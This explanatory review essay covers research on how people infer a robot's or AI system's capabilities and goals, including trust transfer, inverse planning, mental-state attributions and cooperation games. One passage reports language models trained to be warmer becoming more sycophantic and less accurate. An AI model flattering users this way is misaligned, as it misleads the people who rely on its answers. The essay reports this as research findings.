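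Measurement error may explain part of the shortfall. The strictest analysis used only 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials because it excluded replies that failed certain checks, such as replies in which confidence in the system rose after a mistake. Random error in the remaining replies would probably make people look slower to learn than they were. But looser checks gave similar results, between 0.47 and 0.49.

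This finding seems to conflict with research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey as evidence that a few visible errors can lower trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, even when the algorithm is better than the alternative. Both could be true, because the figure of 0.52 pools successes and failures, and so could combine a strong reaction to failures with a very weak one to successes. People can also stop using an algorithm without changing their opinion of it much. If the passenger prefers to drive herself whenever she rates the car below 0.78, a drop from 0.80 to 0.76 is enough to make her take over.

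The timing of evidence also matters, but not consistently. The psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn showed in 1992 that people sometimes give too much weight to early evidence and sometimes to late evidence, so a robot's first mistake does not necessarily do the most harm.

The count also gives every failure equal weight, which people don't do. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a participant who doubted that a robot could follow a moving object because it had just failed at the much easier task of getting around a stationary one. This reasoning is sensible if both tasks need the same skill, but it can mislead when a task that is easy for people is hard for the robot.

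### Appearance and advertised abilities

Before a robot has done anything, people may judge it by its looks or its maker's claims. A human-like face might affect their judgment as if they had already seen the robot succeed a few times. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, cite earlier research suggesting that human-like design can make trust more resistant when a system becomes less reliable, as seeing earlier successes would.

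Their own experiment tested a different cue, the number of functions on display. They showed 270 American Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines with a panel from an "AI Assistant" beside it. The panel contained either just a summary of the post or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. They randomly assigned which version each person saw and whether that person also saw a short explanation of the assistant's output.

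People who saw three functions rated the assistant as having a wider range of functions, with a standardised effect of 0.40. They also rated it as more intelligent, but that effect was 0.13 and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The explanation didn't make the assistant seem more intelligent either.

Mao and colleagues also measured trust in the assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence, the three grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues proposed. The table shows how the extra functions affected each, then how closely each correlated with two of the participants' other impressions.

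| Kind of trust | Effect of showing three functions | Link with perceived intelligence | Link with seeming like a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Integrity | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Benevolence | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Showing three functions had no statistically reliable effects. Perceived intelligence was much more strongly linked to how people judged the assistant. People who rated its intelligence one standard deviation higher tended to rate its ability 0.65 standard deviations higher, and also tended to think it more honest and more concerned with their interests.

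These results are only weak evidence that perceived ability spills over into other kinds of trust. Participants answered all the questions in one survey, so someone who liked the assistant could have rated it highly throughout. The link between perceived intelligence and trust in the assistant's ability also partly reflects overlapping questions, since the intelligence scale asked how competent the assistant was. Randomly varying the assistant's functions can't settle whether there is a spill-over, because the extra functions barely changed how intelligent it seemed.

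The experiment provides little evidence about appearance, because the assistant was equally human-like for everyone. Still, participants who saw it as more like a person tended to consider it more benevolent. After accounting for perceived intelligence, Mao and colleagues found no reliable link between how much the assistant seemed like a person and trust in its ability.

### From one task to another

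The count rule covers repeated attempts at one task. To study how people guess whether a robot can do a new task, Soh and colleagues recruited 32 people on a university campus and showed them two machines. One was a Fetch, a real wheeled robot with an arm, which picked up household objects and moved around a room. The other was a simulated self-driving car, which parked or drove through junctions and roundabouts while participants watched from the driver's seat through a virtual reality headset.

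Participants first sorted each machine's 12 tasks by type and difficulty. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine to succeed at three of the tasks. Next they watched it either succeed twice or fail twice at tasks of a single type and difficulty, and rated the original three again. The failures were mild, such as missing an object or stopping short of a parking space, because the researchers didn't want people to lose all trust in the machine.

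After the household demonstrations, people's trust in the robot for a new task differed from their trust for the task they had watched by an average of 0.28 points if the tasks were of the same type and 1.78 points if they were not. Changes in people's ratings are better evidence that trust transfers between tasks, because two tasks could have had similar ratings before the demonstrations. Ratings also changed more for new tasks of the same type. They changed a little for tasks of the other type, so seeing the robot pick up a cup had some effect on whether people trusted it to cross a room. The drone experiment showed the same pattern, but more weakly, when the drone's job changed from photography to fire-fighting.

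The difficulty of a new task also affected how much trust carried over to it. Among people who had watched the car succeed, trust in a new task differed from trust in the task they had watched by 1.25 points when the new task was easier, and by 2.43 when it was harder. This makes sense, because a car that can reverse into a space between parked cars can presumably drive forwards into an empty one. The published averages for household tasks are 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, which contradicts the sentence they appear in, so they are probably the wrong way round. Only about half of the 32 people watched successes, so the result comes from a small group. People who watched failures seemed to carry their distrust over more readily to harder tasks, but that result didn't meet the researchers' 1% threshold for significance.

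Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about trust in the machine. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in it for tasks of the same type and difficulty as those they had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of a different type. General trust therefore predicted much less well whether a person would trust the machine with a type of task they hadn't seen it do.

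### Trust as a function over tasks

Soh and colleagues therefore treat trust in a robot's capabilities as a function that gives each task its own level of trust between 0 and 1, rather than as one number for all tasks. Each demonstration changes the whole function, but most for tasks that resemble the one people saw.

To use this idea for prediction, the researchers needed a way to measure resemblance. They turned the description of each task into a list of 50 numbers, using a language tool that gives similar lists to words with similar meanings. Their models then learned to place the tasks in a smaller space. In the Bayesian model, the similarity of two tasks depends on the distance d between them in this space:

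similarity = e^(−d²)

At a distance of 0.5, the similarity between two tasks is 0.78, so success at one substantially raises trust in the robot at the other. At a distance of 2, the similarity is 0.02, and the success has almost no effect on that trust.

This kind of similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why people generalise more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than from easy tasks to hard ones. The researchers' best solution was to give the model imagined past experience, like the imagined attempts in the count rule. Trust starts low for a task that resembles the imagined failures, and raising it takes more evidence.

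The neural model uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of what has happened so far. It learns from the data how each demonstration should change that memory, instead of assuming that people follow Bayes' rule. It then combines the memory with a description of the task to predict trust. The hybrid model makes the Bayesian update and adds a learned correction.

Soh and colleagues tested the models on people left out of the training data, and separately on tasks left out of it. They compared these models with one in which trust is a single number that rises and falls, and with one in which trust never changes. The table gives the average error in predicting trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

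| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Neural | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Bayesian with imagined experience | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Bayesian without it | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Single number | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Trust never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

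An error of 0.158 is slightly less than one point on the original seven-point scale. The hybrid model had the lowest error in every column, but its advantage over using a single number is modest. For new people and household tasks, the difference is 0.024, or about a seventh of a point. The advantage is larger for new tasks, where a model that distinguishes between tasks should help most, and it reaches 0.059 for driving.

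The Bayesian model without imagined experience had the same error as the single-number model when it predicted new people's trust in the car. Information about which driving tasks were similar apparently didn't help much until the model could also treat some tasks as harder from the start.

The new tasks were also similar to those the models had learned from. When the researchers held back the task of picking up a lemon, for example, the models could still learn from tasks with five other objects. Word meanings are a crude guide to what a robot can do. After a robot successfully navigated around some obstacles, one model predicted that a person's trust in the robot to "navigate to the moon" would be 0.83.

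The hybrid model offers some further evidence that people don't simply apply Bayes' rule, since its learned correction was sometimes large even when the Bayesian update was close to zero. But removing the Bayesian part made its predictions worse, perhaps because there was too little data to learn everything from scratch.

### Guessing what a language model can do

People learn which abilities go together largely from their experience of other people. For example, someone who can do calculus can nearly always do arithmetic. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, don't necessarily follow this pattern, so people can misjudge what a chatbot can do if they reason about it as they would about a person.

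Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people's guesses about what a language model can do. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 sets of test material on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

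Most random pairs of questions had no effect on people's estimates. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, gave them no reason to change their minds about arithmetic. To find pairs that did have an effect, the researchers trained a program to predict which ones would. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, the program correctly distinguished them 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time.

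On average, the program predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. The survey responses followed the same pattern. The difference doesn't prove that people were too harsh, because a wrong answer also has more effect than a right one under the count rule if people expect the model to be right most of the time. The program also predicted that a correct answer to a simple question about colours would do little to raise people's confidence in a hard chemistry question, while a wrong one was more likely to change it. Soh and colleagues' participant reasoned about the robot in much the same way.

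Some of these guesses were badly wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that a basic arithmetic problem would be answered correctly, but Llama-2 70B, a language model from Meta, got it wrong. The model also kept track of the players' positions in one puzzle about a football team but failed at another with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can do worse in practice. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If there are 100 questions of each kind, a user who understands the first model gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. If she assumes that the second model can do all mathematics, she gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. She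 is worse off with the second model only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps.

They tested this idea on eight language models, using their program to stand in for people's beliefs. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best at 0.569. When a wrong answer mattered 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 had the lowest score by a small margin, with 0.379 compared with 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca. With that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in answers that turn out to be wrong. By a rough calculation, that confidence would average 62 or 63% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca.

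That small difference is weak support for the claim that more capable models mislead people more. Nobody in the study chose whether to use a model, since the researchers worked out the choices from predicted beliefs. The language models are also several generations old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's guesses to change as people learned more about what such systems can do.

### One AI system with uneven skills

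*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports real choices made over a longer series of answers. Participants worked with what appeared to be one AI system on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time in grammar, 60% in travel and 90% with pictures. Participants did all three tasks in a random order, with ten questions in each. They either answered each question themselves or let the system answer. They then saw the correct answer and the system's answer, even if they had answered the question themselves, and estimated how likely the system was to get the next one right. They could therefore keep learning about the system without using it, unlike the passenger who gives up on her car.

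People seemed to carry over some of their estimate from one task to the next. If one person's final estimate in a task was 10 points higher than another's, her first estimate in the next task was about 3 points higher. But this comparison doesn't separate carry-over from differences between people. Someone who is generally optimistic about AI will give high estimates in both tasks, even if nothing carries over.

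When an analysis in the paper's appendix compares each person only with themselves, the 3 points shrink to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main text doesn't discuss this result. This stricter analysis also has a weakness, because each person changed tasks only twice. A person's first estimate in the second task also influences their last estimate in that task, which tends to make carry-over look smaller than it is.

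The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. When the system had been 10 points more accurate in the previous task, people's first estimate in the next one was about 0.9 points higher. At that rate, someone who had just done the picture questions would start about 5 points higher than someone who had just done grammar. Because the order was random, optimistic personalities can't explain this. But the system was always bad at grammar and good with pictures, so something else about those tasks could have contributed. Some carry-over seems likely, but it may well be smaller than the headline figure.

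The researchers treat any carry-over between tasks as a departure from rational belief, which seems too strict. Participants were dealing with one system throughout, and without other information they could reasonably suspect that a system that is bad at grammar would also be bad at planning trips. The experiment had no benchmark for how strong that suspicion should be.

People were more likely to delegate when they believed the system was more accurate. If a person had an even chance of delegating, raising her estimate of its accuracy by 30 points would increase that chance to about 63%. The relationship was strongest for grammar questions and weakest for picture questions, where people delegated more often anyway. Self-confidence separately reduced delegation.

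The paper's introduction describes these as beliefs from the previous task, but the analysis uses the estimate each person gave just before the choice, usually after the previous question in the same task. It doesn't directly test whether a good experience with one task leads people to delegate another. Judging by the published figures, any such effect would probably be small. With the larger estimate of carry-over, a final belief 10 points higher in one task would raise a 50% chance of delegating the first question of the next task to about 51.4%. Having just done the picture questions instead of the grammar questions would raise it to a little over 52%.

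## How people judge what a robot is trying to do

A passenger in a self-driving car can see whether a merge succeeded, but not why the car merged where it did. If it sped up and cut in front of a lorry, it might have been saving time, or it might have calculated that braking was more dangerous. To judge what the car is trying to do, she has to infer which goals would have made that choice the best one.

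### Reasoning backwards from a choice

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a formula. Planning starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

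The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, the prior, is how likely the observer thought each goal was before she saw anything. The middle term is the probability that an agent with a given goal would act this way in these surroundings. She multiplies these two terms for each possible goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

The middle term requires some idea of how goals lead to actions. Baker and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes the best action for its goal, but not always:

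P(action | goal) ∝ e^(β × value of the action for that goal)

Here β measures how consistently the agent acts on its goal. When β is zero, the agent acts at random, and as β rises, the agent takes the best action more reliably.

Suppose the passenger thinks her car is equally likely to put time first or safety first. For a time-first car, merging ahead of the lorry is worth one point more than merging behind it, and for a safety-first car it is worth one point less. If β is 1, the time-first car will merge ahead 73% of the time and the safety-first car 27% of the time. So if she sees it merge ahead, she should raise her probability that it puts time first from 0.5 to 0.73. If β is 2, she should raise it to 0.88. If β is 0, she learns nothing, because the car chooses at random whatever its priorities are. She therefore needs some idea of how competently the car plans before she can infer its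 priorities.

To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a gap in the central wall, which gave the dot a shortcut to one of the goals. If the dot went round the wall anyway, people rated that goal less likely than when the dot took the same path in a maze without a gap. They seemed to be considering what the dot would have done if it had been heading for that goal.

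Predictions from the best version of the formula, which assumed the dot could occasionally change its goal, correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings. But a simple rule of thumb, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards, correlated at 0.96. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the formula and 0.91 for the rule of thumb.

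The overall correlations therefore favour inverse planning only slightly. Better evidence comes from a few mazes where the dot's latest moves fitted two goals equally well. People still rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other because of the dot's earlier route. Inverse planning predicted this difference but the rule of thumb didn't.

Baker and colleagues told participants that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species. The results therefore concern how people identify a goal once they assume there is one. They don't show that people would make this assumption about a machine.

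### Inferring costs and rewards together

An agent that passes up a reward may not care about it, or may find it too hard to get. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people consider both possibilities from early childhood. On this account, observers assume that an agent estimates the utility of each available plan and chooses the plan with the highest:

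utility = reward − cost

The effort an action takes depends partly on ability, since a high shelf is harder to reach for someone who climbs badly. In one experiment, five-year-olds learned that one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and that another liked both equally. Both puppets took the cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

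The children could infer how well each puppet climbed because they already knew what it liked. If they had instead known how well the puppets climbed, they could have inferred what the puppets liked. If they had known neither, either preference or climbing ability could have explained the choice of cookies.

Beliefs about ability also affect judgements of goodwill. Two-year-olds watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another succeed only after several attempts. When both puppets then refused to help a parent work the toy, the children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort. Adults also seem to consider both effort and reward. Another paper with the same main title, *The naïve utility calculus*, reports that a model that infers both effort and reward fits people's judgements better than simple models of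 goals alone.

Agents can also be mistaken about their costs and rewards. In another puppet experiment, four-year-olds saw two puppets choose the same unfamiliar fruit, and one puppet said "yuck". The children correctly identified that puppet as the one that had never seen the fruit before. Similarly, a drone that flies into a storm and fails may be programmed to accept high risks, or its software may overestimate its chances of success.

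People can misjudge a robot's goal when its software rewards something that looks like a drawback. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people normally assume that actions are undesirable in themselves and outcomes are rewarding, and look for other explanations only when this one fails. A passenger whose robotaxi takes a longer route might therefore suppose that it is avoiding a dangerous junction, when its software actually rewards distance because the company charges by the mile.

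### Unable or unwilling

A robot that turns down a difficult job poses the same puzzle as the puppets. Suppose a robot photographer is either able or unable and either cautious or risk-taking, with all four combinations equally likely. An able robot always succeeds in clear weather and succeeds 66% of the time in storms. An unable one succeeds 66% of the time in clear weather and never in storms. Each robot knows its own success rates.

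This hypothetical example uses the success rates of Xie and colleagues' drones but not their decision rule, because the low-capability drones probably didn't base their decisions on their own success rates.

The robot chooses a small reward in clear weather over a large one in a storm. That rules out the able risk-taker, which would have chosen the storm. The able cautious robot would choose clear weather because it avoids gambles, and the two unable robots would choose it because they would certainly fail in the storm. These three types now each have a probability of one third.

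The robot then succeeds. An able robot was certain to, while an unable one had a 66% chance, so the probabilities become:

able and cautious: 1 / (1 + 0.66 + 0.66) = 0.43

each unable type: 0.66 / (1 + 0.66 + 0.66) = 0.28

The observer is now less confident that the robot is able than she was at the start, when she put the probability at 0.5, even though it succeeded at its only attempt. Its choice of the easier job lowered her confidence more than its success raised it. She is also more confident that it is cautious, with a probability of about 0.72.

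If the robot then succeeds five times in a row in clear weather, the probability that it is able and cautious rises to 0.80. The two unable types remain equally likely, at 0.10 each, because they behave identically. A single failure would rule out the able cautious robot and leave each unable type at 0.5. The observer would then know that the robot was unable, but she would know no more about its attitude to risk than before she started watching.

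To separate two explanations, she needs an observation that is more likely under one than the other. For the unable robots, that means a choice between options they can achieve. Suppose the robot can stay at base for one certain point or try for two points in clear weather. Under the scoring rules from the drone experiment, the unable cautious robot scores the certain point at 0.69 and the attempt at 0.66, so it stays. The unable risk-taker scores them at 1.11 and 1.62, so it tries for two. The table shows what all four types would do, assuming the earlier choice was between 2 targets in clear weather and 5 in a storm.

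| Type of robot | Clear weather or storm? | One certain point or try for two in clear weather? |
|---|---|---|
| Able, cautious | Clear weather | Tries for two |
| Able, risk-taking | Storm | Tries for two |
| Unable, cautious | Clear weather | Takes the certain point |
| Unable, risk-taking | Clear weather | Tries for two |

If the robot picks clear weather and then the certain point, it must be unable and cautious. If it picks clear weather and then tries for two points, it could be either able and cautious or unable and risk-taking. An observer can't tell which by watching it repeat these choices, but might be able to from the results, since a failure in clear weather would show that the robot is unable.

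She could also take over and send the robot into a storm. A success would show that it is able, while a failure would leave a 25% chance that it is able. Because she picked the destination, the result depends only on the robot's skill, not on its attitude to risk. But she doesn't see what it would have chosen for itself.

People mix up a robot's capability and its intention. In the drone experiment, they mistook a cautious low-capability drone for a capable one. Xie and colleagues also report that average risk-taking ratings differed by about 0.08 between drones with the same attitude to risk, and by about 0.2 between drones with different attitudes. Some of the 0.08 difference may be chance, but some of it probably arose because people mistook differences in skill for differences in intention.

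Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, build this uncertainty into a definition of trust. They suppose that a person has several possible descriptions of a machine in mind, each of which covers both what it can do and what its goal is. Her trust in it for a particular task rises with her estimate of the chance that it will meet her standard:

P(meets the standard) = sum over all descriptions of P(meets the standard | description) × P(description)

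After the robot's first success, this gives an 81% chance that it will succeed again in clear weather and a 28% chance that it will succeed in a storm.

Considering complete descriptions avoids the mistake in Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula of multiplying ability and willingness as if they were independent. In the example, the robot has a 0.43 probability of being able and a 0.72 probability of being cautious. The probability that it is both is 0.43, rather than the 0.31 that multiplying gives, because an able robot that chose clear weather must be cautious. Even if ability and attitude to risk are unrelated among robots in general, watching one robot's choices makes an observer's beliefs about the two depend on each other.

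### Choosing examples that reveal a robot's goals

A passenger can learn little about a self-driving car's priorities from most of its driving. On an empty motorway, it will stay in its lane at the speed limit whether it puts time or safety first. Huang, Held and colleagues therefore tested whether a computer could pick more informative examples of a car's driving in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017).

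Their simulated car scored each possible path on several features, such as how close it came to another car and how hard it accelerated, and took the path with the best weighted total. The researchers set the weights so that the car was not overly cautious about other traffic. A program then searched 21,216 motorway situations for up to ten that would best help an observer work out the weights.

To do this, the program needed a model of how the observer learns. A perfect reasoner would rule out any weights that would have produced even a slightly different path, and would need only one example. People can't detect such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also tried five models of a less exact observer. In the most successful one, the observer rules out a set of weights only if it would have produced a path far enough from the one she saw.

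The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant watched the examples chosen under one of the six models, then predicted which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations. They also rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 7, and the rating counted in their favor if they were right and against them if they were wrong.

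People who saw the examples from the most successful forgiving model scored higher than those who saw the single example meant for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025). This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers picked the best of five models before comparing. Showing more examples made no difference in itself, since the number of examples was almost uncorrelated with people's scores (r = 0.03). The chosen examples did not do significantly better than a typical random set of eight (p = 0.23).

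The researchers then noticed that people were overgeneralising. People who had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle but never behind one tended to think it would always merge ahead. In situations where it would merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging.

So Huang and colleagues added examples to show both of the car's strategies in each kind of situation. The chosen examples then did better than the original random set (p = 0.049). Random examples that covered every strategy did not do significantly better than that set (p = 0.159), which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the model of the observer was useful. But the chosen examples and the random ones that covered every strategy may not differ reliably from each other. The overall benefit of covering every strategy is also uncertain. The paper reports an F statistic of 1.82 and a p-value of 0.07, but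 that F would give a p-value of about 0.18. The reported p-value would be right if 1.82 were a t statistic.

The overgeneralising is perhaps the most useful finding, because inverse planning doesn't predict it. An observer who had worked out how the car weighs speed against distance from other vehicles would expect it to merge ahead when there was room and behind when there wasn't. People seem instead to have learned that this car cuts in. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may learn some behaviour directly, without working out the objective behind it. A passenger who has seen one aggressive merge might therefore be wrong about the next one, even if her general impression of the car is fair.

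The participants also had an easier job than a real passenger. The simulated car always took the best path for its weights, so hard braking never resulted from poor control.

### What people assume before they have evidence

An observer who sees only uninformative choices has no reason to change her prior belief. Suppose a passenger starts out 90% sure that the car puts safety first, as she does. With the earlier figures and a β of 1, she should be 77% sure after seeing it merge ahead of one lorry, 55% after two and 31% after three. If she rides only on empty roads, she should remain 90% sure, however many trips she takes.

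There is little direct evidence on how often people assume that a machine shares their goals. The drone experiment can't show what people assume unprompted, because Xie and colleagues warned participants that the other agent might have different aims. It does show that a label can affect the intentions people infer. Both groups worked with the same software, but participants who thought their partner was human found its decisions more like their own than the robot group did. They also gave it higher ratings for risk-taking (p = 0.02).

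Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, cite earlier research in which people attributed more human-like minds to machines that behaved politely or had been described as if they were people. In their own experiment, they randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video. One video explained how the models generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as companions.

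The videos follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance explains it by its mechanism, the design stance by what the system is for, and the intentional stance by beliefs and desires. *Intentional or Designed?* says that people who take the design stance towards AI assume that a system runs on algorithms and on objectives that its creators set. When the passenger asks what her car is trying to do, she can therefore mean what the company built it to achieve (the design stance) or what the car itself wants (the intentional stance).

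After the videos, participants rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, feeling tired and having intentions. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos affected other attitudes, including trust in the models' output, but not these ratings. Nine months later, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study with 604 people.

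The companion video described language models as having agency and intentions, so some participants may have repeated what they had just heard. Intentions were also only one of the 40 items, so the overall increase doesn't show how much that rating rose. And a person who agrees that a chatbot can have intentions hasn't said what she thinks they are. The video could make her more willing to talk about a chatbot's goals without making her better at predicting its choices.

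### Whether the question produces the answer

The wording and context of a survey might change what people ascribe to a machine, just as a five-minute video can. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) provide some evidence on this in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, for which they asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states from 1 to 100. States related to intelligence, such as planning and deciding, averaged 59, while emotions and feelings averaged 12. The ratings clustered into these two groups, so people were clearly not answering at random.

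The same people also rated whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences. The average rating was 22, but half gave 6 or less, and 43% chose the lowest possible answer. Colombatto and colleagues report that the other 57% attributed some possibility of consciousness to it. That group includes anyone who chose even one point above the lowest answer, so a yes-or-no question might have produced a much smaller figure.

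About half of the participants gave these ratings after a quiz with advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Their average rating for consciousness was 24, compared with 19 for those who gave their ratings first. The difference was just significant by the usual test (p = 0.045), but a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit a difference and no difference, slightly favoured no difference. The order of the tasks may have had a small effect or none.

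The answers also differ between surveys. In one from 13 months earlier, only 33% of people chose the lowest rating for consciousness. That survey didn't include the quiz, but the quiz probably doesn't explain the change, since people who took it first gave higher ratings. People's opinions may have changed as they got used to chatbots, or the two samples may have differed. Colombatto and colleagues also cite research in which reading just three answers from a language model made people attribute more mental capacities to it.

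Some of the variation seems to come from lasting differences between people. *Intentional or Designed?* describes a 2020 study by Bossi and colleagues in which people's brain activity at rest predicted whether they would tend to explain a robot's behaviour by intentions or by its design. The survey question can't have produced this resting activity. Most plausibly, people have fairly steady views about which mental states suit a machine better than others, but how high their ratings are depends on how researchers present the machine and ask about it. A stronger test would ask the same people the same questions on different days, with no video or quiz in between.

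Ratings of this kind are also a poor measure of inferred intention, which doesn't depend on whether the machine has a mind. Asking a passenger what her car will do next is more useful, because that question has a right answer. Huang and colleagues asked this kind of question with their four paths, as did Xie and colleagues when they asked where the drone would go.

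## Other experiments on ability, goodwill and the choice of a machine partner

In the drone game, people could overrule the drone's choices, but its lack of skill affected them either way. This may be why inferred capability added so little to overall trust as a predictor of their decisions. Other researchers have varied ability and intention in different games, and some have let people refuse a machine partner altogether.

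Most of these experiments use two terms from social psychology, competence and warmth. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024), in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, describe competence as how effectively someone can achieve their interests, and warmth as how well their goals and interests fit one's own. By these definitions, competence is close to inferred capability and warmth is close to intention alignment.

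In everyday use, though, warmth also means a friendly manner. A self-driving car that greets its passenger by name is warm in this sense. It would be benevolent if it cared about her welfare for her own sake, and its goals would align with hers if it weighed time against safety as she does. A car could have any one of these qualities without the others. Some researchers measure them separately. In *Just like a Human?*, for example, Plagge and Jucks asked students to rate both the warmth and the benevolence of a chatbot.

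In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) found across nine studies that people see AI systems as warmer when they pursue interests aligned with human ones. But a warm manner is poor evidence that a system serves its user well. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to give warmer answers, and the models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points.

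### Four partners in a game of coins

McKee and colleagues studied cooperation by having 501 people play a game called Coins with AI agents. Two players move around a small room and pick up coins, each in one player's colour. In the original rules, a player earns 1 point for any coin, but taking one of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. The pair does best overall if each player takes only coins of their own colour, although either can gain by taking every coin.

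The agents learned to play by trial and error, and the researchers controlled how much each one valued the other player's points:

utility = own reward × cos θ + other player's reward × sin θ

A selfish agent had an angle θ of 0°, so only its own points counted, and it took coins of both colours. A prosocial agent had an angle of 45°, which gave both players' points a weight of 0.71. A coin of its own colour was therefore worth 0.71 to it, and a coin of the other player's colour was worth 0.71 × 1 − 0.71 × 2 = −0.71, so it learned to leave the other player's coins alone.

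To vary skill, the researchers made some agents error-prone and others steady. Each move an error-prone agent chose had a 50% chance of being replaced with a random one, while steady agents always made the move they chose. Agents were also either selfish or prosocial, which gave four partners in all.

In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each agent. After every round they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was, and after every second round they said which of the last two agents they preferred. The second study repeated this with 99 people and added 2 points to each player's reward whenever someone took a coin, so nobody could lose points.

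The third study kept the new rewards but gave participants a real choice. Each of 301 people played one round with one agent, rated it, and then decided whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Their pay depended partly on their score.

People noticed the differences between agents. In the first study, they rated prosocial agents warmer than selfish ones, with averages of 2.52 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 4, and steady agents more competent than error-prone ones, with averages of 2.53 and 2.00. The table shows how these ratings related to which agents people preferred. An odds ratio above 1 means that a one-point higher rating went with a stronger preference for the agent. R² measures how well a model fits, with a maximum of 1.

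| | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Stated preference | Stated preference | Choice to play again |
| Odds ratio for warmth | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Odds ratio for competence | 0.78 | 0.81 | No significant effect |
| R² using both ratings | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| R² using the player's score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The third study used a different kind of R², so the R² values can be compared only within a column. The odds ratio of 2.10 in that study means that if a person had an even chance of playing with the agent again, rating it one point warmer would raise that chance to 68%. Prosocial agents scored 1.35 points higher for warmth than selfish ones in that study, and a difference of that size would raise an even chance to 73%.

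People were assigned to agents at random, so the agents' behaviour must have affected how often people came back. The evidence about warmth itself is weaker, because enjoying the round may have led people both to rate their partner as warm and to want another round.

The comparison with the player's score is also less impressive than it looks. The screen showed only the last three coins anyone had collected, with no running total. People never saw the score, so it isn't surprising that their own impressions predicted their choice better than it did.

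Participants did not delegate anything either, since those who kept their partner still made all their own moves. Their choice was closer to deciding whether to share the road with a self-driving car than to deciding whether to ride in one.

### When a partner's skill does harm

McKee and colleagues had expected people to prefer competent partners, but in the first two studies competence counted against an agent. One explanation is that skill makes a selfish partner more harmful. The benefit of having a partner in this game is roughly:

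benefit = coins the partner collects × value of each of those coins to the player

If the second number is negative, a more skilful partner is worse for the player. Under the original rules, a player never gains points from a coin her partner collects. A selfish agent takes coins of both colours about equally, so she loses an average of 1 point for each coin it takes and can no longer collect that coin herself. Prosocial agents take coins that are worth nothing to her, so their skill helps her only by keeping them from running into her coins by accident. Under these rules, preferring clumsy partners is close to the self-interested choice.

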